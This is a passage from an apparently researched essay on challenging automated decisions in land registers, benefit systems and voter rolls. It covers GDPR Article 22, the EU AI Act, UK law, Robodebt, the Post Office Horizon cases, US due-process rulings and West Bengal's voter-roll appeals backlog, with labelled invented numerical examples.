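This shows Leila that the choice of model may have decided her case, but most of the models still refuse her. A bank that reverses such a decision risks its own money, whereas a land registry might give somebody else's flat to a stranger. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision. For a land register, disagreement between models should be enough for a caseworker to look at the application, but not for the registry to accept it.

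The last kind is evidence that the model never considered. For example, the seller might visit the office and confirm the sale. Freiesleben and colleagues state a theorem that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the probabilities are exact. This is true in general only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose an office with a threshold of 0.90 gives 100 applications a probability of 0.91 each. It accepts them all, and 9 are false. New evidence then shows that 50 are certainly genuine and the other 50 have a probability of 0.82. The office refuses the second group, 41 of which are genuine, so its mistakes rise from 9 to 41. By its own standard it has still improved, because a threshold of 0.90 implies that a wrong acceptance is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. But when an office is this strict, more evidence can leave genuine applicants worse off as a group.

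Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own what-if questions to a model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit is there because unlimited questions could reveal private data or let someone reconstruct the model. In a land registry, a forger could also use them to learn how to get past the model's checks. Leila would not have thought to ask about a fraud report she didn't know existed, so an office should show people the facts it used before inviting their questions.

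### A decider who did not make the entry

In England, a dispute over an application to change the land register can be decided outside the office that keeps the record. A person who objects to an application writes to HM Land Registry and gives her grounds. If the registrar considers the objection groundless, he rejects it. Otherwise he tells the applicant about it and can't complete the application until the dispute is settled or decided. If the parties can't agree, the registrar must refer the dispute to the Property Chamber of the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the registry. A judge hears the evidence and decides, or directs one of the parties to start a court case. The loser can seek permission to appeal.

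The law discourages baseless objections in several ways. The registrar checks an objection first, and an objector who then loses at the tribunal may have to pay the other side's costs. She also has a legal duty not to object without reasonable cause, and anyone who suffers a loss because she broke it can sue her. These risks may also deter a person with a good case and little money.

This procedure is available only while an application is pending. If software has already changed the register, the owner has to apply to change it back. The other side can then object, which may take the case to the same tribunal, but by then someone may have relied on the entry.

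Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people accept decisions partly because they can have them reviewed impartially, and that remedies should correct the rule as well as the outcome. Correcting the rule matters most when errors repeat, since a tribunal that corrects only Leila's file would leave the faulty link between fraud reports and flats in place.

The safest reviewer is someone who has the source documents, did not approve the entry and has the power to reverse it. Running the same model again on the same data is not an independent review, and a different model may repeat the first one's mistake if both use the same wrong record. A caseworker can look at the original documents, but may defer to the software if she sees its answer first.

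### Legal rights against automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, whether the software uses fixed rules or a learned model. It allows such decisions if the person consents, a contract requires them or legislation authorises them. When the decision is based on consent or a contract, the person has an express right to human intervention, to give her point of view and to contest the decision. Public registers normally rely on legislation, which must contain its own suitable safeguards, so a person challenging a public record may have to look for her rights in a national statute.

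The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted Article 22 broadly. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, which Noguera describes in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, the Court held that an automated credit score is itself a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a flag on a benefit claim could count as a decision if officials almost always follow it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the person must be able to understand which of her personal data the software used and how, according to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to describe how different data would have changed the result. As Leila's case shows, such a description can be true without revealing the mistake. An office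 might also argue that a fraud report about a flat is not the buyer's personal data.

The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) adds a right to an explanation of harmful decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, with some exceptions. The office must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not require it to make a new decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, recommends guidelines that would link explanations to enforcement and redress.

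The right to an explanation in Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and appears to have kept that date. In July 2026 the EU postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. An office might still argue that the right has no effect until the postponed sections apply, because they contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk. They also contain the duty to tell people about the use of high-risk AI, so for now a person may be entitled to an explanation without the Act requiring anyone to tell her that AI was used.

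In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally permitted automated decisions with safeguards since 5 February 2026, with tighter limits on the use of special category data such as health data, as Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) explains. An office that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must inform the person and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Unlike the express right in Article 22, these duties apply to public bodies acting under a statute. Organisations have also had to follow new rules on data protection complaints since 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

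| Law | Land registers | Identity registers | Benefit rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated changes that seriously affect a living person, but not a company | Fully automated refusals and removals | Fully automated refusals, cuts and debts |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Not on the high-risk list | Some migration, asylum and biometric systems, but not civil registers in general | AI that assesses eligibility for essential benefits, but probably not simple fixed rules |
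| UK Act of 2025 | As under Article 22, with an express right to contest | Same | Same, with tighter limits where the decision uses health data |

An error like the one at 11 Mill Lane may fall outside all three laws. Software that only turns a scanned card into data may not make a "decision", and the AI Act generally treats narrow tasks of this kind as low-risk. Article 22 and the UK safeguards also don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if that person made the same mistake. Someone affected by such an error needs the general right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, or a right under the law governing the register.

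### Public lists of AI systems

Many governments now publish lists of the AI systems they use, and Canada's first federal list appeared in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems on it in *Bureaucratic Silences* and concluded that such lists risk offering "visibility without contestability". Entries describe what a system does and who built it, but almost a quarter don't specify the data it uses, and entries often leave out its limitations and the part officials play. One entry describes software that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers "when certain criteria are met". A refused applicant could learn from this entry that the software exists, but not which criterion she failed.

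Research from the Netherlands supports the criticism. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, cite a study by Nieuwenhuizen that found more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports that the published information was too abstract for outsiders to use, and warns that merely declaring a risk assessment may give the public a false sense of security.

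Defenders can reply that these lists are useful inside government. Nieuwenhuizen found that filling in an entry in one made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how to manage its risks. Journalists, ombudsmen and campaign groups may also be able to use technical information that most people can't, and to notice patterns across many cases. An official who discovers that a system has no legal basis could prevent more wrong entries in people's records than many individual objections would correct.

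That is a good reason to keep the lists, but it does not answer the complaint that a person can't use them to object. They would be somewhat more useful for this if each decision letter named the system involved and the public entry named the office that hears challenges and can correct the record. A voluntary standard from Eurocities, a network of European cities, already has a place for objection procedures. The person would still need to see the evidence in her own file, since the owner of 11 Mill Lane could not learn from a general description of the reading tool that the card said 17.

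## Who bears the doubt while a dispute lasts

A judge who has heard both sides may still be unable to tell whether an entry is right, for example because the employer who knew the facts has closed or two old documents contradict each other. In that case, the side that has the burden of proof under the law loses. A separate rule determines what the person affected keeps until the decision, for instance whether her pension continues during an appeal.

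The rule on who must prove a claim and the rule on who bears the loss until it is settled can favour different sides. In New South Wales, someone who lodges a caveat can hold up a sale for weeks but must still prove her claim. A benefits office may have to prove that it overpaid someone, yet be allowed to stop her payments as soon as it suspects an overpayment. A person is worst off when both rules go against her, as they did for hundreds of thousands of Australians under Robodebt.

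### Robodebt

Robodebt used a fixed rule to calculate debts. It averaged the annual income in a person's tax record over the year's fortnights, then based the debt on the difference between that average and the income the person had reported while on benefits (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*).

In an invented example with simplified benefit rates, Priya does casual work and claims benefits for ten fortnights of the year. She earns $400 in five of them and nothing in the other five, and reports her earnings correctly. For the remaining 16 fortnights she works full-time for $1,500 a fortnight and claims nothing. The full benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. Her income for the year is $26,000, so the software assumes she earned $1,000 every fortnight.

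| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in the ten benefit fortnights | $400 in five, nothing in five | $1,000 in each |
| Benefit due | 5 × $450 + 5 × $600 = $5,250 | 10 × $150 = $1,500 |
| Overpayment | None | $3,750 |

Most of the income behind this debt came from months when she was not on benefits. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the later inquiry, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

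The department asked people like Priya to explain the discrepancy. She would have needed payslips or bank statements for particular fortnights, possibly from years earlier, since the scheme reached back to 2010-11. If she did not provide enough information, the discrepancy became a debt. The department left people to obtain these documents themselves, though they had no power to compel anyone to produce them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department did have that power.

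It was reasonable for the department to ask people about a mismatch with their tax records, since they usually know best what they earned. But it was wrong to treat a missing answer as proof of a debt. The tax record showed that Priya had earned money at some time in the year, which she had never denied, but it was no evidence of what she earned in the fortnights when she claimed. In November 2019 the government conceded this point in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, accepting that the decision-maker had nothing before it capable of showing that Amato owed a debt.

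By then the department had been collecting for four years by cutting later benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. It unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the judgment that approved the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

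The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Beach quotes passages showing that government lawyers had seen the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 they advised that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. A minute to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the cabinet proposal said it needed none, and did not mention averaging.

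The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard benefit appeals, also rejected averaging in many decisions. The department kept using it, so a person who appealed could win while others with the same kind of debt continued to pay.

A group action begun in November 2019 settled in 2021 for about $112 million. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two group members tried to reopen the settlement, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement of up to $548.5 million in addition to the first. According to SBS, about 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million of this as compensation.

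The new settlement partly reverses the old burden. People from whom the government took more than they owed can accept a fixed $1,750 without providing evidence. Others who received a false debt can claim $1,000 if they show that it caused them loss. Claimants who want more have to document their losses for an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, gives expected dates of October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 onwards for individual ones, so some people will have waited more than a decade.

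### The presumption that a computer was working

English criminal courts face a similar problem when the evidence against a defendant comes from software. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred parties from using a computer-produced document as evidence unless they showed that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Gazette reported that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose". Parliament repealed it with effect from 2000.

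Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant need only show that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it was not. Even this can be hard, because, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, a defendant is unlikely to have the necessary evidence without access to the system, which usually belongs to the other side.

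The Post Office's accounting program, Horizon, was conventional software that did not use machine learning. It reported nonexistent shortfalls in branch accounts, and prosecutors charged the sub-postmasters who ran the branches with theft, fraud and false accounting. Mayer Brown's *Technology in Disputes* (2025) reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, which an Act of Parliament quashed in May 2024. One defendant, Seema Misra, was pregnant when she went to prison on her son's tenth birthday.

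The civil courts could be just as hard on sub-postmasters. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton over a shortfall of about £25,000, and in 2007 the High Court held that he had to prove that the accounts he had signed were wrong. Castleton, who had no lawyer, lost the case.

The presumption was only one cause of these injustices. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. Defendants could have rebutted the presumption with that material. Section 69 did not always protect people. In the debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), Lord Beamish described a Northumberland postmistress whose conviction had only just been overturned. The Post Office had prosecuted her in 1998, while the section was still in force. A duty to disclose known faults, with penalties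 for breaking it, might have helped these defendants more than a different presumption.

The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. Its proposed scope covered evidence that software generates, including AI, but excluded material that a device merely records, such as text messages and breathalyser readings. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to restore section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The minister, Baroness Levitt, agreed that defendants found it extremely difficult to prove a fault, but called the amendment too broad. Criminal courts receive text messages, medical records and vehicle-licensing printouts every day, and she feared that having to prove every system reliable could bring the courts to a standstill. She saw a better case for a rule about convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence.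 Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

Parallel Parliament's record shows that by 10 March the peers were instead discussing a change through the Criminal Procedure Rules. One peer complained that this would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. The bill became law on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026), and the presumption still appears to be in place.

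In the United States, a draft federal rule would put the burden on the party offering the evidence. Under proposed Rule 707, quoted in the National Law Review, a court could admit certain machine-generated evidence without an expert witness only if it met the reliability standard for expert testimony. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant and that the rules committee chose in May 2026 to gather more opinions.

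### Software with no single correct behaviour

Asking whether Horizon was working properly makes sense because its designers meant it to add up a branch's transactions, which have one right total. A learned model has no comparable specification for each case. Its designers measure how often it is right across many cases, so a model expected to be right 97 times in 100 is still working normally when it gets the other three wrong.

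A court could correctly presume that a model was working and still reach the wrong conclusion about a claim it flagged. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model checks 10,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are false. It flags 90 of the false claims and 297 (3%) of the 9,900 honest ones. The model has performed as its designers promised, but 297 of the 387 claims it flagged, or 77%, are honest.

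The presumption would also be harder to rebut. A defendant who searches the program for a bug may find none, because the mistake comes from patterns in the training data, not from a faulty line of code. A large language model may even give different answers to the same question while working normally.

Whoever relies on a learned model's output should have to show how often such outputs are wrong in similar cases and produce some evidence besides the output itself. This would make some cases slower and more expensive. Lawal, Paul and colleagues warn in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (2025) that the necessary expertise, including training for judges, can be costly. They also want continuous monitoring of any reform, because the present rule stayed in place for many years while it contributed to miscarriages of justice.

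The English proposals concern criminal trials, but most disputes about land and benefits go to tribunals or civil courts. The same statistical problem arises there. In the invented example, an official who treats a flag as proof will be wrong about most of the people flagged.

### How much proof a keeper may demand

Placing the burden of proof on the person affected is often fair. Someone who wants to change a long-standing entry should normally bring evidence, since otherwise anyone could alter a register just by saying it was wrong. In *Deldits* (March 2025), a Hungarian case, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much evidence a record keeper may demand.

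An Iranian refugee received asylum in Hungary in 2014 because he was transgender. He had given the authorities certificates from a psychiatrist and a gynaecologist, but they registered him as female. In 2022 he asked them to correct the entry under Article 16 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. They refused because he had not proved he had undergone gender reassignment surgery.

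The Court held that the accuracy of data depends on its purpose. If the register recorded gender to identify him, the right entry appeared to be the gender in which he lived, not the one assigned to him at birth. The authority could require relevant and sufficient evidence that the entry was wrong, but only what it could reasonably expect him to provide. It could not require surgery. Hungary's surgery requirement was an administrative practice with no proper basis in legislation, and it interfered with the right to bodily integrity. The Court also considered it unnecessary, since medical certificates could be enough.

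*Deldits* leaves the burden of proof on the person who wants the correction, but requires only reasonable evidence from them. This limit matters most when the record keeper already holds the proof, as the Hungarian authorities did. At 11 Mill Lane, a statement from the owner that the council had never carried out repairs there might be enough. The council should then have to find the card in its own store, instead of asking her to prove what is written on it.

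### What the person keeps in the meantime

A fair burden of proof does little for someone who is evicted before the hearing. The US Supreme Court considered the same problem with welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City gave recipients notice and let them object in writing before it stopped their payments, but they could appear before an independent official only afterwards. The Court held that the Constitution required a hearing first, because an eligible recipient whose payments stopped might lose "the very means by which to live while he waits".

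The hearing could be simpler than a full trial, but the city had to give its reasons in advance, let the recipient speak and question hostile witnesses, and allow her to bring a lawyer. Someone impartial had to decide the case on the evidence presented at the hearing. These requirements would have exposed the weakness of a Robodebt claim, because an official would have needed evidence about particular fortnights.

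Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court declined to extend this protection to disability benefits. George Eldridge had filled in a questionnaire about his health, and officials used medical reports to conclude that he was no longer disabled. They let him respond in writing and then stopped his payments. The Court set out three factors for deciding what procedure someone is due:

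- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative work of the safeguard

The majority applied them and found that a later hearing was enough. Recipients did not have to be poor to get disability benefits, so they might have other income, and medical reports were less likely to depend on a witness's honesty. Anyone who won would receive full back payment. But the wait for a decision after a hearing could exceed a year, and Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had already lost their home and furniture, which back payment did not undo.

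### Comparing expected loss with cost

The three factors can be written as a comparison. An extra safeguard is worth having when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the chance of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, p₁ is the chance with the safeguard, L is the harm that later repayment would not repair, and C is the safeguard's cost per case. Writing the test as a formula shows which facts matter, though the Court did not use one and said that financial cost alone was not decisive.

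Suppose, again with invented figures, that an office flags 100 people who each receive £800 a month, and that 20 of them are eligible after all. If the office stops an eligible person's money, she will win it back months later, but by then debts and the loss of her tenancy will have cost her £3,000. Hearings beforehand cost £200 each and identify 16 of the 20. They reduce the chance of a wrongful stop from 20% to 4%, which avoids an expected loss of 0.16 × £3,000 = £480 for each person flagged.

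The office must keep paying everyone until the hearing, and it recovers only half of what it pays to people who turn out to be ineligible. After a two-month wait, it has paid each ineligible person £1,600 and lost £800 of that. The cost per person flagged is then £200 + 0.8 × £800 = £840, so the safeguard fails the test. If the hearing is held within two weeks, the cost falls to £360 and the safeguard passes.

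| People flagged who are eligible | Wait for the hearing | Expected loss avoided per person | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 100 | Two months | £480 | £840 |
| 20 in 100 | Two weeks | £480 | £360 |
| 77 in 100 | Two months | £1,848 | £384 |

The last row uses the fraud model from the earlier example, which was wrong about 77% of the people it flagged, and assumes that the hearing still identifies four in five of the eligible ones. In this case, even a slow hearing is worth its cost. So a procedure that was adequate when caseworkers chose whom to investigate may become inadequate when software chooses, and the keeper has to measure the error rate again.

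The choice of measure can decide the result. In *Mathews*, the parties put forward reversal rates ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. The lower figure counts everyone who didn't appeal as correctly refused, and the higher one covers only people determined enough to pursue an appeal. A keeper could get a better estimate by fully investigating a random sample of flagged cases.

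A suspended land sale needs a different calculation, because protecting one private person delays another. Suppose a registry flags sales of £400,000 houses, and 2% of the flagged sales are forgeries. It holds each flagged sale for ten days while a caseworker contacts the registered owner through an independent address, which exposes three forgeries in four. The expected loss avoided is 0.02 × 0.75 × £400,000 = £6,000 per flagged sale. If the check costs £50 and the delay costs an honest seller £1,000 on average, the expected cost is £50 + 0.98 × £1,000 = £1,030, so the hold is well worth it.

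During a six-month hold, buyers would withdraw and mortgage offers would expire, so an honest seller might lose £15,000 on average, which brings the cost to £14,750. On these figures, a ten-day hold is justified if at least 1 in about 290 flagged sales is forged, but a six-month hold is justified only if at least 1 in about 21 is. A registry can therefore reasonably stop a sale for a few days on a weak suspicion, provided somebody tests the suspicion before the delay becomes long.

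The Supreme Court reached a compatible result in *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991). A man suing Brian Doehr for assault had obtained a $75,000 attachment against Doehr's house without a prior hearing, which reserved the house as security in case the plaintiff won. Doehr could still live there, but an attachment makes a house difficult to sell or mortgage. The Court found the procedure unconstitutional, noting that the assault had nothing to do with the house and that nobody had shown Doehr was about to sell it or otherwise put it out of the plaintiff's reach.

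### The keeper's side

Keepers have good reasons to worry about payments they cannot recover. Someone who has spent her benefit on rent often cannot repay it, and suing her may cost more than the debt. The money also comes from a budget that serves other claimants. In his dissent in *Goldberg*, Justice Black predicted that a government unable to stop payments quickly would investigate applicants exhaustively before paying them, so eligible people would wait longer for their first payment. Similarly, a land registry that could not suspend a suspicious sale without a hearing might check every application more slowly.

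But a keeper notices the cost of paying too long more readily than the cost of stopping too soon, because only the first shows up in its accounts right away. Australia's government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Instead, it had to refund the money it had unlawfully recovered, and the two settlements will cost it up to $660.5 million on top of that.

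To reduce its losses without leaving an eligible person with nothing, an office can hold hearings quickly, pay a reduced amount during a long dispute, or recover an overpayment in small instalments from later benefits. In land disputes, the penalties for baseless caveats and objections serve the same purpose.

For benefits that people live on, I would continue payment until an official has looked at the evidence and the recipient has had a chance to answer it. An exception is justified where the keeper has strong evidence that the recipient does not exist, as when a criminal group claims under invented identities. Stopping those payments causes no hardship, and the money would be almost impossible to recover. Neither a flag from a learned model nor a missing form is enough for this exception, since the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed how easily officials can mistake ordinary families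 for fraudsters. Before stopping payment, the office should try to reach the person, and it should resume payment at once if she replies.

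## When challenges outnumber the people who can hear them

A hearing that comes years late is of little use, and more than two million people in the Indian state of West Bengal face that delay. In 2025 and 2026, the Election Commission of India re-registered the state's voters in an exercise called the Special Intensive Revision. Software flagged millions of voters as doubtful, and judicial officers then removed 2.7 million people from the roll. By August 2026, 19 tribunals had received 3.8 million appeals and decided about 2% of them.

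### The flags

Voters could stay on the roll without producing documents if they linked themselves or a relative to the roll of 2002. Weeks before the draft roll was due, the Commission switched on software to check these links. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, found that it flagged a voter if:

- more than six voters had linked themselves to the same person on the old roll
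- the age gap between the voter and a parent was outside the range of 15 to 45 years
- a grandparent was less than 40 years older than the voter
- a relative's name did not match the old roll
- the voter's gender did not fit the name given

Genuine voters can break any of these fixed rules. If a man's three children and four adult grandchildren all linked themselves to him, the software would flag all seven. It would also flag a woman whose father was 46 when she was born.

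The rules relied on a digital copy of the old roll, and a senior election official told the Collective that nobody had tested its quality. Software that reads scanned pages usually uses learned models, so the system probably combined rules with learned models, but the Commission has not published how it worked. In December 2025 the Commission admitted that an incomplete conversion of the 2002 rolls from PDF files had made its system mark some voters as unlinked even though local officials had linked them. According to Prabal (2025), in *SIR row*, the system had already generated hearing notices for these voters, and the Commission told its staff to hold back any notices they had not yet served.

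In mid-December the software's list of suspect links contained 13.1 million voters, or 17% of the roll. By 2 January it contained 9.5 million. The Commission did not explain how it had resolved the other cases. District officers who asked for written guidance on the flags had not received any when the Collective published its report.

### The judicial officers

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ordered judicial officers to examine the flagged cases because it saw a lack of trust between the Commission and the state government. There were then about 5 million cases and 250 officers. Odisha TV reported the court's estimate that the work would take 80 days even if each officer decided 250 cases a day, or less than two minutes per case in an eight-hour day. The court brought in more officers, some from neighbouring states. By 31 March, nearly 700 officers had decided about 4.7 million of some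 6 million cases, according to The Statesman's *SC told 47 lakh ‘logical discrepancy’ cases adjudicated in West Bengal* (2026).

The software selected the people whose eligibility these officers would question. The officers found 2,716,393 people ineligible, about 45% of those whose cases they examined. The Wire reported that the people under examination included the state's chief secretary and some of the judicial officers who were checking other people's documents.

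The Wire (2026) also examined individual appeals. Md Nehal Uddin Anwer, an accountant, received a notice that his father's name did not match the 2002 roll. He brought his father's full 2002 entry to a hearing, and the officers removed him anyway. Firoza Bibi, a domestic worker who cannot read, says she received no notice of the grounds for her removal. Her voter card spells her name "Firoja", and that one-letter difference probably caused the removal.

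The Wire classified the surnames on the published lists of removed voters and estimated that about 70% of the people listed were Muslim, compared with less than 24% of the state's electorate. Such classifications are rough, but errors in them are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The lists do not show how much of the gap came from the flags and how much from the officers' decisions.

### The appeals

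On 10 March the Supreme Court ordered that a body of judges be set up at the Commission's expense to hear appeals. The Commission set up 19 tribunals on 20 March, headed by former chief justices and senior judges. Removed voters had 15 days to appeal. The state voted on 23 and 29 April, by which time the tribunals had cleared only 1,607 voters, according to The Pioneer's *West Bengal Tribunals clear 0.26% of 25 lakh voter appeals*.

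By 7 August people had filed 3,810,620 appeals, and the tribunals had decided 82,782. Of these, 75,443 ended with the voter on the roll and 7,339 with the voter off it. The official count mixes appeals by removed voters with appeals against people who had kept their place, so the 91% who ended up on the roll can't be taken as the share of removals that were wrong. If a tribunal rejected an objection to a voter who had never left the roll, the count would record her as "included", just like a voter who had won her place back.

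The decided cases may also be unrepresentative, because the tribunals might have taken simple or well-prepared files first. ThePrint's *Bengal SIR* (2026) reported that the tribunals had allowed only 61.5% of the 6,581 appeals decided by mid-May. Results also differed by district. In Birbhum, 173 cases ended with the voter on the roll and 1,091 with the voter off it. The figures are strong evidence that many removals were wrong, but they cannot establish the error rate for all 2.7 million.

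### Who filled the queue

On 25 August, counsel for the petitioners told the Supreme Court that only about 700,000 appeals came from people seeking restoration. By this account, the other 3.1 million challenged someone else's inclusion. The Commission gave a very different breakdown in September.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Appeals filed | Appeals decided | Filed by removed voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
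| 7 August | State election office | 3,810,620 | 82,782 | Not stated |
| 25 August | Petitioners' counsel | About 3.8 million | Not restated | About 700,000 |
| September | Election Commission | 3,831,429 | 126,194 | 2,221,118 |
| 23 November | Petitioners' counsel | Nearly 3.8 million | Just over 100,000 | About 2.2 million |

The figure of 700,000 was probably out of date. According to Bar and Bench, another lawyer told the court in early April that almost 700,000 people had already appealed and several hundred thousand more were preparing to. By November the petitioners' own counsel was using the Commission's division.

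The queue had not shrunk from 3.7 million to 2.2 million, although some reports in November gave the smaller figure as the number of appeals pending. That figure counts appeals filed by removed voters, while the larger one counts undecided appeals of both kinds. Even if all 126,194 decisions had been on removed voters' appeals, about 2.09 million of those appeals would still have been waiting in September.

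The remaining 1.6 million appeals were still a very large number of objections to other people's entries. In October the Commission told the court that officers of the state's Chief Electoral Officer had filed the appeals against inclusions without referring the matter to it. According to Roy, in *West Bengal SIR appeals against voter inclusions filed by State CEO's office*, the officers relied on a Supreme Court order of 1 April that let election authorities appeal. The petitioners' counsel disputes that authority. The voters concerned had already won their cases before a judicial officer. In effect, the office that kept the roll had put its own appeals in the same queue as those of the people it had removed.

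The Commission also denies that the removals changed the election. The Supreme Court had upheld the legality of the revision on 27 May, but Derek O'Brien, an MP for the Trinamool Congress party, asked it to order new polls in 31 constituencies. Roy reports in *SIR did not affect electoral results* that the Commission replied that only an election petition can challenge a result. It added that O'Brien had wrongly counted dead, absent and duplicate voters, whose removal never went before the judicial officers. Excluding those voters, the removals in four constituencies were fewer than the votes by which his party had lost. That comparison is relevant to who won those seats, but it doesn't show that any particular voter's removal was correct.

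### People who did not appeal

The Wire used the figure of 700,000 to calculate that about 2 million removed people had not appealed. The Commission's later figures reduce this to about 495,000, though the number would be higher if some people filed twice or if the appellants include people removed at another stage.

People who missed the 15-day deadline could lose welfare benefits as well as their vote. The state government decided to keep paying benefits to people who had appealed, at least until the tribunals ruled. The Wire reported a senior official as saying that those who had not appealed "would not receive benefits under any government scheme". A person who could not read the notice, or never received one, could therefore lose her food rations because she had not filed an appeal over her vote. The policy also gave people who did not care about voting a reason to appeal, which made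 the queue longer.

Lawyers raised the loss of rations with the Supreme Court on 23 November. According to the Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR*, Justice Joymalya Bagchi said the case was confined to the electoral rolls. The Hindi newspaper Jagran, however, reported that the court asked the state to respond to the allegation.

### How long the queue is

In their first 150 days, the tribunals made about 552 decisions a day. The Wire subtracted all 82,782 decisions from 700,000 restoration appeals, which left 617,218. At 552 a day, the remaining appeals would take about three years, even if the tribunals heard nothing else. The same calculation with the Commission's figure of about 2.09 million gives more than ten years.

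The tribunals have since become faster. They decided 43,412 appeals between 7 August and the Commission's September count, which was public by 21 September, or at least 965 a day. At that rate, the restoration appeals would take about six years. The Supreme Court has said that the tribunals should finish before the parliamentary election of 2029, according to Bar and Bench's *West Bengal SIR*. If that election begins in April, they will need to decide about 2,450 restoration appeals a day from December 2026. At the recent pace per tribunal, this would take 48 tribunals instead of 19.

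The statewide average hides large differences between districts. Murshidabad district had decided 595 of its 748,216 appeals by September, only 108 more than on 7 August, and at that pace it would need centuries to decide the rest.

The length of such a queue depends on four quantities:

T = (F × r × a) / μ

F is the number of flagged cases, r is the share that end in removal, a is the share of removed people who appeal, and μ is the number of appeals decided each day. The first row of the table uses rounded figures from West Bengal, and the other rows are hypothetical. All of them assume that 45% of flagged cases end in removal and that the tribunals hear only restoration appeals.

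| Cases examined | Share who appeal | Tribunals | Time to clear the queue | Removed people who never appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 82% | 19 | 6.3 years | 486,000 |
| 13.1 million (the December list) | 82% | 19 | 13.7 years | 1.1 million |
| 3 million | 82% | 19 | 3.1 years | 243,000 |
| 6 million | 26% | 19 | 2.0 years | 2.0 million |
| 6 million | 82% | 38 | 3.1 years | 486,000 |
| 3 million | 82% | 38 | 1.6 years | 243,000 |

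Halving the number of flags shortens the queue as much as doubling the number of tribunals, and probably costs less. It also spares the people no longer flagged from having to prove their eligibility. A stricter threshold would reduce the number of flags, but if it discarded the weakest ones, officers would probably also remove a larger share of the people still flagged.

The fourth row has the shortest queue of the rows with 6 million people flagged, but only because most of the people removed gave up or never knew they could appeal. Waiting time alone is therefore a poor measure of an appeal system, since a keeper could reduce it by shortening the deadline or making the form harder to complete.

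### Limits, automatic review and priority

One remedy is to limit how many entries a keeper may flag at once. If the law required a decision on every appeal within 60 days, tribunals deciding 965 appeals a day could handle 57,900 per batch. At West Bengal's ratio of flags to appeals, each batch could contain about 157,000 flags.

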